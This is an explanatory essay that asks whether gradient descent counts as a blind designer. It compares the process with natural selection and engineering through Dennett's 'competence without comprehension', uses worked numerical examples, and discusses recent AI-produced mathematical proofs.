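# Design without a designer, and whether gradient descent counts as one

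## How natural selection and gradient descent work

Natural selection shaped the eye and the wing. It acts on populations. Some members leave more descendants than others because of how their bodies work, and whatever made the difference becomes more common. Gradient descent shapes artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots and image recognisers. It repeatedly makes slight changes to the numbers inside a program so that the program's errors shrink. Nothing in either process understands what the process produces. Yet the eye looks designed, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it is, because natural selection does real design work through what he called "competence without comprehension". If an eye can have a design without a designer, is the same true of a trained network?

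### The watch and the eye

The best-known argument that design needs a designer comes from the English clergyman William Paley, who imagined finding a watch on a heath in *Natural Theology* (1802). A stone might have lain there for ever, but the watch's parts work together for a purpose and would fail if they had another shape or order. Its materials also suit their uses. The brass wheels do not rust, the steel spring is elastic, and the glass cover lets people see the hour. Paley concluded that the watch had a maker "who comprehended its construction, and designed its use", and held that this would follow even if the watch kept bad time or had parts whose function nobody could find. He argued that the eye is an instrument like a telescope, so anyone who infers a maker from the telescope should also infer one from the eye. As evidence, he noted that a fish's lens is rounder than a land animal's,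 as the laws of optics require for focusing light that enters the eye from water.

Charles Darwin once found Paley's design argument conclusive. By the time of the *Origin of Species*, he still thought it scarcely possible to avoid comparing the eye to a telescope, but he asked whether it was presumptuous to infer a similar origin. He proposed instead that the eye began as a layer of transparent tissue and that small inherited improvements accumulated over a very long time. In "My Religious Belief", a chapter of his autobiography, he wrote that Paley's argument "fails, now that the law of natural selection has been discovered". We could no longer infer that the hinge of a bivalve shell had an intelligent maker just because a door hinge has one. Most of Paley's description survives this objection, since the parts of the eye do fit together and serve vision. Darwin rejected the inference from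 that fit to a mind that comprehended it. He did not conclude that natural selection is itself a designer, and saw no more design in it than in the course of the wind. Dennett accepted the biology but disagreed with Darwin about whether to use the word "design".

### What natural selection requires

Natural selection needs rather little to get going. According to Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, perhaps the most commonly cited summary is the one that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, named three conditions:

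1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
2. Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
3. Parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to future generations (heritability).

While all three conditions hold, the population evolves. In 1985 Lewontin called them both necessary and sufficient. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* treats his 1985 statement as a conditional about what to expect of a trait if the conditions apply to it, not as a claim about any actual species.

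The conditions leave out much that people associate with Darwin. They specify no mechanism of inheritance, so cultural transmission would do as well as genes. They also do not require a struggle over scarce resources. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and the strain that divides faster still becomes a larger share of the whole. The "individuals" need not be organisms either. Lewontin describes experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues in which the population consisted of loose RNA molecules in a tube, with the building blocks of RNA and an enzyme that copies it. Occasional copying mistakes produced mutants. Normally, the original RNA and one resistant mutant both doubled every minute. When the experimenters added a chemical that interferes with copying, the original doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates,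 a mutant that starts as one molecule in a thousand becomes the majority after about 39 minutes, provided the supplies last. Nothing in the tube aims at resistance. Copying mistakes supply the mutants, and the chemical changes which of them multiply fastest.

Biologists call this kind of variation blind, meaning that a change is no more likely to occur because it would help. Blind variation still has causes, and some changes may be much more common than others. Darwin, in a passage quoted in a note to his autobiography, compared variations to the broken pieces of rock that a builder fits together into a house. Physical laws gave each piece its shape, and nobody supposes that they did so for the builder's sake. In directed variation, by contrast, the direction of a change already reflects what would help.

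### What gradient descent does

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. It multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the results through more layers of the same kind to produce an output. The weights determine what the network does. They are usually random at the start of training, so the output is useless.

To improve it, people first choose a rule that measures how badly the network does on a set of training examples. The resulting number is the loss. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, points out that a biologist might prefer to think of the loss with its sign reversed, as a fitness that training raises; the mathematics is the same. Training then repeats one update, for every weight at once:

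new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. If it is positive, raising the weight increases the loss, so the rule lowers the weight, and if it is negative, the rule raises the weight. A weight that strongly affects the loss moves further than one that barely affects it. The learning rate is a small number that people choose, and it scales all the steps.

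The gradient is hard to find for weights deep inside the network, which affect the output only through the layers after them. Backpropagation solves this with the chain rule of calculus. The computer first runs the network forwards and stores the intermediate results. It then works backwards from the loss, computing how the loss depends on the output, how the output depends on the last layer, and so on down to the first weights, multiplying these derivatives together. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made the method widely known.

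A network with two weights is enough to show a whole step of gradient descent. Its output is w1·w2·x, where x is the input. The one training example has x = 1 and a target output of 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The weights start at w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 1.

In the forward pass, the first weight turns the input into 0.5, and the second weight multiplies that by 1. The output is 0.5, which is 0.5 short of the target, so the loss is half the square of that gap, or 0.125.

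The backward calculation starts with the rate at which the loss changes with the output, which equals the error, 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The second weight multiplies a signal of 0.5, so its gradient is −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25. The first weight's gradient is the error multiplied by the second weight and the input, which are both 1, so it is −0.5 × 1 × 1 = −0.5. This is twice the second weight's gradient because a small change to the first weight moves the output twice as far as the same change to the second.

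With a learning rate of 0.1, the update gives w1 = 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 and w2 = 1 + 0.025 = 1.025. The new output is about 0.564, and the loss has fallen from 0.125 to about 0.095. A second step lowers the loss to about 0.071. The steps keep getting smaller as the error shrinks, because the error is a factor in both gradients.

Real training sets may hold billions of examples, and computing the gradient over all of them for each step would be wasteful. Stochastic gradient descent instead draws a small random batch, called a minibatch, and uses the gradient for that batch alone. The batch gradient approximates the full gradient, with an error that depends on which examples are drawn, so the changes in ordinary training are directed but also partly random. Suppose the tiny network had a second example with the same input and a target of 0. The best single answer to both would be 0.5, which the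 untrained network already gives, so the gradient over both examples would be zero. But a batch containing only the first example would still push both weights up, and a batch containing only the second would push them down by the same amount.

### The same task by random mutation

We can also improve the two-weight network without a gradient, starting again from w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 1. We toss a coin for each weight, raising the weight by 0.05 on heads and lowering it by 0.05 on tails. If the mutated network's loss is below 0.125, we keep it. Otherwise, we restore the old weights and toss again. The two tosses give four equally likely mutants.

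| Change to w1 | Change to w2 | New output | New loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.578 | 0.089 | keep |
| +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.523 | 0.114 | keep |
| −0.05 | +0.05 | 0.473 | 0.139 | discard |
| −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.428 | 0.164 | discard |

The method works. Half of the mutants are improvements, and the best one beats the gradient step because it moves the weights a little further. One trial gives an average loss of about 0.113, which is still progress, though slower than reaching 0.095.

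In the second row, the rise in w1 helped and the fall in w2 hurt, but the test gives a single score for the whole network, so the bad change was kept because the good one outweighed it. In the third row, a helpful change to w2 was discarded along with a harmful change to w1. Working out how much each part contributed to a success or failure is called the problem of credit assignment. A chess player who has lost after sixty moves faces the same problem. Backpropagation solves it for small changes by computing a separate number for each weight. The mutation test doesn't solve it, and compensates by running more trials.

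A random mutation moves each weight in the right direction only by chance. This hardly matters with two weights, but with twenty, the chance that they all move the right way is about one in a million. Roughly half of all sufficiently small mutations still reduce the loss, however many weights there are, but they reduce it by less as the number of weights grows, because most of a random change goes in directions that don't affect the loss. In a network with a million weights, a random step typically changes the loss by about a thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same length. One could estimate the gradient by nudging each weight separately and running the network each time, but that takes a million and one runs for every example. Backpropagation finds the gradient with about as much computation as two runs.

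The coin-tossing procedure simplifies natural selection. Real selection is probabilistic, so harmful variants sometimes spread and helpful ones often vanish. Sexual reproduction also shuffles genes into new combinations, which over many generations can separate a good mutation from a bad one that arose beside it. But the procedure gets the order of events right, since each change arises without regard to its effect and is tested only afterwards. Biology has no equivalent of the backward pass, which would have to calculate how an animal's number of offspring would respond to a small change in each of its genes.

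### What an engineer does

An engineer would instead solve the two-weight problem from the formula. The output is right whenever w1·w2 = 1, so the engineer would set w2 to 2 directly, without small steps, and would run the network only as a check. Nobody can do this for a language model, which is why people train such models instead of writing down the weights.

Paley gave a good description of how an engineer works, though he was arguing for something else. In his account, an instrument-maker knows a principle, applies it, and suits means to an end. His example is the coloured fringe that glass lenses put around whatever one sees through a telescope. An optician asked how the eye copes with the same difficulty, noticed that it combines substances that bend light by different amounts, and corrected the telescope by combining different kinds of glass. The optician could give a reason for each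 step in advance. The fringe came from the way glass separates colours, so a second material could cancel it. An engineer in this sense represents a goal, has a model of how the parts will serve it, and can test a plan before building anything. This is an ideal at one end of the comparison, since actual engineers also tinker and copy things that work without knowing why.

### Five respects of comparison

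The three ways of producing something that works differ in at least five respects.

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Nobody | The people who choose the loss and the data | The engineer or a client |
| Is variation blind or directed? | Blind | Directed by the gradient, with some noise | Directed by reasons |
| Is there lookahead? | No | The local slope only | Yes, in plans and models |
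| Does anything represent how the product works? | No | Each weight's local effect on the loss | Yes, the engineer's model |
| Is there a population? | Yes | Usually one network | Not needed |

Some of these cells are less certain than they look. CuriousApe11 (2023) also questioned the comparison as a whole in a short forum thread, *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*. Natural selection shaped the brain's architecture and its rules for learning, whereas gradient descent adjusts the weights inside an architecture that people chose. On this view, gradient descent is more like the learning that happens within one animal's life. This is a reasonable warning against applying conclusions about brains to networks. It matters less for the five respects, which concern how each process finds its changes and would apply equally to the evolution of a shell.

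Nobody specified reproduction as the goal of natural selection, and there need not be a single quantity that everything in an organism works to increase. Lewontin gives the example of a mutant particle in the cells of the mould *Aspergillus*. Inside a cell, the mutant particles suppress the normal ones and multiply, but a mould that contains only mutant particles dies. Selection among particles therefore works against selection among moulds. Gradient descent uses one loss at a time, and a person chose the rule for computing it, though nobody chose the weights that result.

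The contrast between blind and directed variation is sharper, and it is the most obvious objection to grouping the two processes together. Arthur places network training and natural selection in the same broad family. He grants that the gradient biases the variation in training, but replies that including biased search in the family seems to do little harm. Whether he is right depends partly on whether following a slope is mathematically different in kind from selecting variants. Some proposed analogies blur the contrast. One reply to CuriousApe11 likens gradient descent to the swimming of the bacterium *E. coli*, which tumbles into a random new direction and keeps going for longer when there is more food. But the bacterium tries a direction before it has any sign of whether that direction is good, and in that respect it is closer to the coin-tossing procedure.

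The worked example shows how much lookahead the gradient provides. The predicted fall in the loss, calculated from the two gradients, is 0.031, and the actual fall is 0.030. The prediction is accurate because the step is short. With a learning rate of 2 instead of 0.1, the same gradients move both weights to 1.5, the output overshoots to 2.25, and the loss rises to about 0.78, six times its starting value. The plain update rule still takes that step because it doesn't check the resulting loss, whereas an engineer who had the formula would have calculated the result and rejected the step beforehand.

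Whether a trained network represents anything is a separate question from whether the training procedure does. Rumelhart and colleagues reported that units in the middle of a network, which are neither inputs nor outputs, come to represent important features of the task. Those representations belong to the trained network, much as a map of the surroundings may belong to an animal's brain, and they do not show that the training procedure represents anything. The procedure computes a gradient for each weight. In the example, the gradients were −0.5 and −0.25, which correctly describe how each weight affects the loss at that moment. Paley's watchmaker knew much more than this, including what the spring was for.

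Lewontin's first condition requires different individuals in a population, but ordinary training has only one network. Each update overwrites its weights, so no versions compete or leave offspring. The coin-tossing procedure also ran on a single network, keeping the old weights only long enough to compare two scores. Its variation was entirely blind, so a process can have blind variation without a population.

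## Dennett's account of design without a designer

Dennett's favourite summary of Darwin's idea came from a hostile critic, R. B. MacKenzie. In 1868 MacKenzie complained that Darwin had put "Absolute Ignorance" in the place of a wise creator, so that to make a perfect machine "it is not requisite to know how to make it". He called this a "strange inversion of reasoning". Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, accepted the summary and rejected only the scorn. Before Darwin, people explained lesser things by greater ones, with God at the top. Darwin reversed this order and explained greater things by lesser ones, including minds, which he treated as late effects.

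Dennett paired Darwin with the mathematician Alan Turing. Before Turing, "computer" was a job title held by hundreds of people who did calculations for scientists and engineers. Many were women with degrees in mathematics. They knew what arithmetic was, but Turing realised that they didn't need to. A machine that responds to one symbol at a time, according to its current state, can do arithmetic perfectly, and such a machine can also follow instructions for any other computation. In a presidential address that the website The Information Philosopher reproduces in part, Dennett joked that the initials of Absolute Ignorance are AI, and compared MacKenzie's outrage to the outrage people feel at the idea of real intelligence in a machine.

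Dennett calls what the two ideas have in common "competence without comprehension". Rathkopf (2017) explains the terms in *Mental Evolution*, a review of Dennett's book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). Competence is the ability to achieve a goal, such as finding food or solving an equation. Comprehension is the kind of understanding people have when they grasp the principles behind a thing and so know why it is as it is. The biologist Niko Tinbergen showed that gull chicks, which look clever when they pester their mothers for food, do the same to almost any object of about the size and shape of a beak.

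Dennett pairs MacKenzie's complaint with Turing's insight, but the two differ in a way that matters for neural networks. MacKenzie objected to the idea that a machine could be made without understanding, while Turing saw that a machine could work without it. Natural selection produces organisms without understanding anything. A pocket calculator works without understanding arithmetic, but the people who designed it did understand arithmetic.

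### A mindless process with predictable results

Dennett (1995) argued in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* that a process without understanding can build things because it can follow an algorithm, and that Darwin had discovered the power of algorithms, though he lacked the word. An algorithm, in Dennett's sense, is a procedure whose power comes from its logical structure and not from the material used to carry it out. Long division, for example, gives the same answer in pencil or in skywriting. Each step must also be simple enough for a machine or a "dutiful idiot" to carry out, and following all the steps correctly must guarantee the result.

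An algorithm in this sense can use chance. Someone doing long division can guess the next digit at random, check it, and move it up or down until it fits. Bad guesses only make the work longer. Dennett's main illustration is a knockout tournament. If 1,024 people enter a coin-tossing tournament, someone is certain to win ten tosses in a row. Each entrant's chance of doing so is one in 1,024, and the winner is no more likely than anyone else to win the next toss. In a tennis tournament, the better player has more than an even chance in each match, so good players tend to reach the late rounds, even though bumpy courts and sprained ankles will knock some of them out.

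Natural selection resembles the tennis tournament. It guarantees that useful variants will tend to spread if the conditions hold. Dennett warned against reading more into this. Evolution produced human beings by an algorithmic process, but it was not an algorithm for producing human beings, just as a tournament must have a winner but not any particular one.

He also asked which processes are not algorithms, and conceded that one could treat any process as an algorithm. His examples included waves sorting the sand on a beach by grain size, and a blacksmith annealing a piece of metal by repeatedly heating it and letting it cool. The heat breaks up some of the weakly joined crystals, which settle into a new arrangement, and under the right schedule of temperatures the arrangements tend to get stronger. Computer scientists borrowed the method as "simulated annealing", in which a program repeatedly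 takes apart and rebuilds a data structure while, in Dennett's words, "blindly groping towards a better" version. He called this one of the major insights behind Boltzmann machines and Hopfield nets, two early kinds of neural network. So in 1995 he was already explaining neural networks by a process that, unlike natural selection, works on a single object with no parents or offspring, though he did not discuss whether this difference mattered.

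### Cranes and skyhooks

Dennett thought Paley was right that a watch contains a great deal of design, that somebody or something had to do the work, and that "work isn't free". He called this work research and development, and pictured it as lifting. Organisms start low, with the simplest things that copy themselves, and after a very long series of small lifts, some of their descendants have eyes and brains.

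People who doubt that natural selection could produce so much design often look for what Dennett calls a skyhook, a "mind-first" force or process that is an exception to the rule that all design ultimately results from mindless mechanism. A miracle would be a skyhook. A crane, by contrast, is a part or feature of a design process that speeds up the slow basic process of natural selection, and that natural selection can itself explain. According to Dennett, sceptics have repeatedly looked for skyhooks and found cranes.

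Sex is one of Dennett's examples of a crane. Species that reproduce sexually can evolve improvements much faster than species that don't. But this cannot be why sex arose, because evolution doesn't select for future benefits, and a parent that passes on only half its genes is at a large immediate disadvantage. Some short-term benefit must have kept sex going, and biologists dispute what it was. Genetic engineering is a crane that people built on purpose. It produced tobacco plants that glow with firefly genes, which ordinary evolution would have had almost no chance of producing, but explaining them requires no miracle if the engineers evolved too.

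The Baldwin effect, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, is a subtler case. Suppose one way of wiring an animal's brain gives it a very useful trick, and all other ways are equally useless, even those that are nearly right. If height stands for fitness, the landscape is a flat desert with one telephone pole in it, and selection has no slope to climb. Now suppose the animals can adjust their wiring by trial and error during their lives. Those born with nearly the right wiring will find the trick sooner and more reliably, so they will be fitter than those born further from it. The pole now has a slope around it, which selection can climb over many generations.

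Backpropagation fits the definition of a crane reasonably well, since it enormously speeds up the search for better weights and its inventors are products of evolution. But being a crane doesn't settle whether it is blind, because some cranes, such as sex, work without anyone understanding them, while others, such as genetic engineering, depend on understanding.

### Reasons that nobody had

The larva of the caddis fly makes a sieve that collects food from water. The sieve looks much like a lobster trap, and the two have their features for similar reasons. People who make lobster traps know most of these reasons, and Dennett prints a diagram from a patent application that explains them. The larva knows none of them, and nothing in the process of natural selection that shaped its behaviour represents them either. Dennett uses the term "free-floating rationale" for a reason why a feature is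 good that no mind has represented. A biologist who works out why the sieve has its shape may be the first to represent the reason, but on Dennett's account the reason already existed. Similarly, a cuckoo chick gets more food by pushing the other eggs out of the nest, without understanding why this helps.

Dennett's best-known pair of examples is a termite castle and the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona. The two look surprisingly alike, but in *Minds, Machines and Evolution* (2017), an interview for the radio programme Living on Earth, he described how differently they came about. Gaudí had blueprints, wrote manifestos, and gave orders to subordinates who gave orders to others. The termites have no architect or leader, and the castle results from each termite responding to what is around it. There are reasons for the shape of both buildings, but only Gaudí could state his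 reasons, reflect on them and improve them.

Gaudí is not a skyhook, because his brain consisted of some 86 billion neurons, each as clueless as a termite. Dennett attributes such a brain's ability to design a church to a second evolutionary process, that of culture. Words and other habits, which he calls "memes" after Richard Dawkins, spread from brain to brain, mutate, and compete for space in them. Brains that acquire these memes can do things that no brain could do unaided.

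We could avoid saying that the sieve has reasons, and say only that larvae with better sieves got more food and left more descendants. Rathkopf observes that Dennett's way of talking about reasons is more a recommendation than the conclusion of an argument. Dennett does give some grounds for it. We cannot compare two hearts as pumps, or two eyes as sources of information, if we can mention only their mass and chemistry. Engineers can also measure how sharply an eagle sees or how well a bat echolocates without assuming anything about evolution, and the results confirm that these organs are very good at what they do. These points strongly support describing organs by their functions, but give weaker support to the claim that the reasons existed before anyone described them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor denied even that natural selection explains the features of living things.

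The idea applies naturally to trained networks. In the two-weight example, 0.5 and 2 are a good pair because their product is 1, and an engineer who had the formula would choose them with that reason in mind. Gradient descent never represents that reason, though it does represent the local effect of each weight, which is more than natural selection represents. The rationale for the finished arrangement is free-floating, like the caddis larva's, until a person works it out.

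### The ladder of creatures

Natural selection tests animals by whether they live or die. Some of the animals it produced can test behaviours in less risky ways. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett arranged animals with and without this ability in what he called the Tower of Generate-and-Test. Darwinian creatures, whose behaviour is fixed at birth, are on the ground floor. Mutation and recombination generate them blindly, and the test is whether they survive in their environment.

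Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, can change their behaviour during their lives. They try one action after another until one has a good result, and next time they try that one first. Skinner regarded this kind of learning as continuous with natural selection. It is risky because an early mistake may be fatal.

Popperian creatures test their actions before they perform them. They have some kind of inner environment that contains information about the outer one, and they use it to weed out the worst options. The philosopher Karl Popper said that this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Dennett thought that mammals, birds, reptiles and fish can all do it to some degree, and that any purely Skinnerian creatures are probably simple invertebrates. Above Popperian creatures he put Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory. These take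 tools from their culture, especially words, and use them to think up better options and better tests. Science is the most deliberate form of this, since scientists also make their mistakes in public, where others can help correct them.

In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, a reply to the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, Dennett (2018) called the creatures deliberate caricatures and admitted that he had said too little about how one kind could evolve into the next. One of the intermediate cases he suggested is a rat that falls ill after eating something and may avoid its smell from then on. The aversion partly serves the purpose of an inner model, since the rat rejects the food before tasting it again, but the rat relies on the smell so mindlessly that an experimenter can easily trick it.

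In the same reply, Dennett warned that we tend to look at evolved minds as an engineer would, with the task already defined. Evolution, he wrote, "simultaneously discovers both means and ends" by climbing whatever hill is nearest and keeping any local progress. Wings, for example, evolved without anyone first setting flight as a goal. Gradient descent differs because people choose the loss before training begins. The difference is smaller for the features a network learns while reducing that loss. A network trained to label photographs may develop units that respond to edges, even though nobody set edge detection as a goal.

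Gradient descent has no obvious place in Dennett's tower. Every floor involves generating options and then testing them, whereas the plain update rule computes one change and makes it without checking the result. Dennett wrote that credit assignment is insoluble for an agent that has no way of "recording one's tracks", and he thought language lets people go back over their errors at leisure. Backpropagation also depends on a record, the stored results of the forward pass, but it needs no language or reflection. A process that understands nothing can therefore assign credit, at least for small changes to weights, even though Dennett associated that skill with the top of his tower.

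### Three axes

By 2017 Dennett was using a cube to describe the range between termites and Gaudí more exactly. He took the cube from Godfrey-Smith's theory of Darwinian populations and gave it new axes for the study of culture. The first axis shows how far anyone comprehends what is happening, the second runs from random to directed search, and the third runs from bottom-up control, in which many parts each respond to local conditions, to top-down control. Dennett put Darwinian processes such as natural selection in the corner where all three values are lowest, and intelligent design by human beings in the opposite corner.

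Rathkopf places shifts in pronunciation near the low corner, because speakers don't notice them, nobody looks for them, and they spread by unreflective imitation. A proof in number theory lies near the high corner, since finding and writing one typically takes understanding, an efficient search and careful control.

His intermediate cases show that the three values do not always change together. The neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that some cells in the visual cortex respond to lines, partly because one of their glass slides happened to have a crack in it. They understood a great deal but were also lucky. Rathkopf also imagines a company that uses machine learning to look for new uses of cancer drugs and finds that one of the drugs helps prevent dementia. The company directs the search from the top and leaves little to chance, but nobody knows why the drug works.

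| Process | Comprehension | Search | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | None | Random | Bottom-up |
| Shifts in pronunciation | None | Random | Bottom-up |
| Hubel and Wiesel's discovery | High | Partly lucky | Top-down |
| Machine search for new uses of drugs | Little | Directed | Top-down |
| Gradient descent | None | Directed | Mixed |
| Proof in number theory | High | Directed | Top-down |

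The row for gradient descent is an application of the diagram and does not come from Dennett or Rathkopf. Its value for search is high because the gradient gives a direction for every weight, but somewhat below the maximum because the starting weights and minibatches are random and the gradient shows only the local slope. Its value for control is harder to settle. A single loss governs every update, which looks like control from the top, but no plan assigns jobs to particular weights, and any division of labour in the network emerges during training.

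Gradient descent is a directed search that doesn't require comprehension. The chain rule supplies the direction, and a computer can apply it without understanding what the network is for, just as Turing's machine can do arithmetic without understanding what arithmetic is. Comprehension and directed search do go together at the two extreme corners, so looking only at those can give the impression that a search has a direction because someone understands the problem.

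A score of zero for comprehension, or very close to it, seems right for gradient descent. Dennett held that comprehension comes in degrees, and a procedure that correctly computes how each weight affects the loss might seem to have a little. But comprehension, as defined above, means appreciating why a thing is the way it is, and a derivative gives the effect of a small change but doesn't explain why the change has that effect. The people who built calculus into the procedure did understand it, but that comprehension is theirs, and it raises the question of whether they are the real designers.

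### What Dennett said about deep learning

Dennett spoke about machine learning several times in his last years, usually as a case of people making use of evolution. In the 2017 interview he said that engineers were learning to harness "evolutionary and quasi-evolutionary processes" to do the hard work. The results were "oracle boxes", which give answers that we have very good reason to believe, although we can't tell exactly how they reach them. He found this "a bit scary". In a talk for Big Think, *AI is evolving on its own. Does that make it dangerous?*, he made the same point with a saying that Francis Crick attributed to Leslie Orgel, "Evolution is cleverer than you are." He counted deep neural networks, reinforcement learning and Bayesian networks among the systems that harness evolutionary processes.

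The last chapter of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* places these systems in a history of culture. Culture at first changed by Darwinian processes, then became "de-Darwinized", in Dennett's term, as people came to understand and direct more of it. In Rathkopf's summary of the next stage, deep learning and genetic algorithms are making some parts of culture "re-Darwinized", which is Rathkopf's own word. Dennett worries that if technology develops in too Darwinian a way, we may lose the ability to comprehend our own creations.

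Rathkopf's example is a program that selects designs for car bodies for reasons that engineers cannot state precisely. The study he cites for it used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of designs, varies them at random and breeds from the best. "Re-Darwinized" describes that process well, but it fits deep learning much less well. A company that trains a network instead of writing a program has moved back towards the termites on the comprehension axis, but not on the search axis, because gradient descent is even more directed than most human tinkering. Culture of this kind is therefore moving towards a different corner of the cube from the one where it started. Dennett's phrase "quasi-evolutionary" allows for this difference, but he does not explain it in these remarks.

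### Novelty and continuity

That looseness is related to an objection Rathkopf raises against the book as a whole. Dennett wants natural selection to be something new, but he also wants it to shade gradually into other things. The book's discussion of patterned ground shows both aims. In some cold places, stones lie in regular geometric patterns that no one arranged. Water freezes between the soil and the stones, and when it thaws it releases some materials faster than others, which sorts them. Dennett uses the case to show that natural selection had precursors, since some things already lasted longer than others before anything reproduced. But he also says that reasons, and the difference between good and bad design, first appeared with replicating molecules and selection among them.

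Rathkopf finds the tension mild at this stage and stronger when Dennett turns to culture. If people consciously redesign much of culture, as Dennett agrees they do, then something other than natural selection is often driving the change, and the word "meme" mostly serves to suggest a continuity with genes. Rathkopf thinks the book gives continuity the greater weight. Dennett could reply that gradual differences can add up to large ones, and that the origin of life had no sharp boundary either. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands a sharp line, but it leaves open which features of natural selection a process can lose while still producing reasons and good design.

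Dennett's texts support two readings, which lead to different answers about gradient descent. If continuity matters most, sorted stones, annealed metal, trained networks and evolved eyes all lie on one scale, and calling gradient descent a designer is easy to accept but not very informative. If novelty matters most, and reasons arrived with things that copy themselves, a network in training seems to lack the source of reasons, because nothing in it reproduces. The loss could stand in for reproduction, since it also separates better from worse, but people chose the loss. Someone who accepts Dennett's whole account of the eye could therefore still reach either conclusion about the network.

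### Comprehension in the process and in the product

On Dennett's view, a process that comprehends nothing can produce beings that comprehend, such as humans. Natural selection produced Gaudí, who understood a great deal about his church, as well as the caddis larva, which understands nothing about its sieve. Designers who comprehend can also make products that do not, such as the calculator. We therefore cannot infer how much a trained network understands from the fact that gradient descent comprehends nothing.

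Dennett also had doubts about the products, but he argued for them separately. In his 2015 answer to Edge's question *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, he said that the public would imagine a humanlike agent inside each impressive new system, when what was really there was "a mindless slave". According to The Economist's *How humans became intelligent*, a review of the 2017 book, he expected computers to become ever more competent but doubted that they would soon develop genuine comprehension, because they lacked the autonomy and social practices that had nurtured it in people. In the radio interview, he said that conscious machines that might treat us as slaves were "hundreds of years away".

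Those views date from 2015 and 2017, and machines have become far more competent since. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that it published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In December Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s. A team of AI agents did the work with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (December 2026).

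In 2017 a proof in number theory could serve as the standard example of the high-comprehension corner of Dennett's cube. Networks shaped by gradient descent now produce such proofs, which creates a difficulty for the cube. Either the networks comprehend some mathematics, or a proof no longer shows that whoever found it comprehended anything.

Dennett's principles favour the first answer more than his predictions did. He told Living on Earth that comprehension is layer upon layer of competence, with no single moment at which it begins. His model of it was a student who leaves school able to do things and to explain, fairly well, what that ability consists in. He had written in 2009 that as a competence grows, it becomes less and less persuasive to insist that it involves no comprehension at all. A system that can find a deep proof and write out why each step follows goes a long way towards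 meeting that standard. A proof is no evidence of autonomy or social practices, so it doesn't affect his point about them. But he used them to explain how people came to comprehend, and it is not clear that a machine would have to do so in the same way.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding. Their complaint is close to Dennett's worry about oracle boxes, since a community can have a correct proof that none of its members understands. But their complaint is about human understanding, and the system that produced a proof could understand it even if its readers don't.

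## The view that gradient descent is a blind designer

People who call gradient descent a blind designer mean that it produces working organisation without foresight and without any representation of what it is making. Its changes to the weights are not blind, because the gradient gives each one a direction. Of the views about gradient descent, the blind-designer view is the closest to Dennett's account of natural selection. The evidence for it comes from the update rule and from structures researchers have found inside trained networks.

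### Foresight and the local slope

The local slope is the only information about the future that the update rule uses, and in the two-weight network it can be too little to find the solution. Suppose both weights start at 0. The output is 0, the target is still 1, and the loss is 0.5. Each weight's gradient is the error multiplied by the other weight, so both gradients are zero and gradient descent never moves. Raising both weights to 1 would solve the task, but changing either weight alone has no effect while the other is 0. An engineer with the formula would see the answer at once. Even the coin-tossing procedure would make progress, since half of its mutants move both weights in the same direction, which raises the output slightly.

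Real networks start from random weights and rarely get stuck this way, but whenever the only path to a better arrangement leads through worse ones, the gradient points away from it. Natural selection has the same limitation, which is why Darwin's account of the eye required each small change to be an improvement. Noise in the minibatches sometimes pushes a network out of a poor arrangement, but only by luck. Many training programs also smooth the steps with running averages of recent gradients, but these averages record slopes the network has already crossed and don't forecast what lies ahead.

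Backpropagation needs the derivative of every operation in the network, so it relies on an exact description of the network, which may resemble an engineer's model. But it extracts only one number per weight from that description, and none of these numbers describes what a group of weights does together. It would compute them in the same way for a network that translates French and for one that plays chess.

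### Two comparisons with evolution

The neuroscientists Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein compared neural networks with evolution in a 2020 paper, "Direct Fit to Nature". As Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) explain the idea in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, a deep network learns by "blind brute-force fitting". Training gradually fits its huge number of adjustable weights to the data. Hasson and his co-authors inferred that brains may learn this way too. Medical Xpress (2020) reported their argument that mindless fitting of big models to big data could give a brain the biases it needs to act and predict in the real world.

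Pandey and colleagues tested part of this by comparing neural networks with chicks. In an earlier experiment, 35 chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first week seeing only one virtual object, from a 60° range of viewpoints. In the second week, they could recognise it from 11 new ranges. The researchers built a virtual copy of the chamber, recorded what a moving animal would see there, and trained networks on the images. The networks also learned to recognise the object, and those that learned from the order of events in time succeeded and failed at much the same viewpoints as the chicks.

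Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, then tested whether networks would learn to group unfamiliar objects by shape. Their networks grouped objects by colour before training and by shape after training on 80,000 images from a simulated chamber. The networks did not learn to group by shape when the researchers restricted where the simulated animal could look or move. These results are good evidence that a fitting process can produce a skill that some psychologists consider innate.

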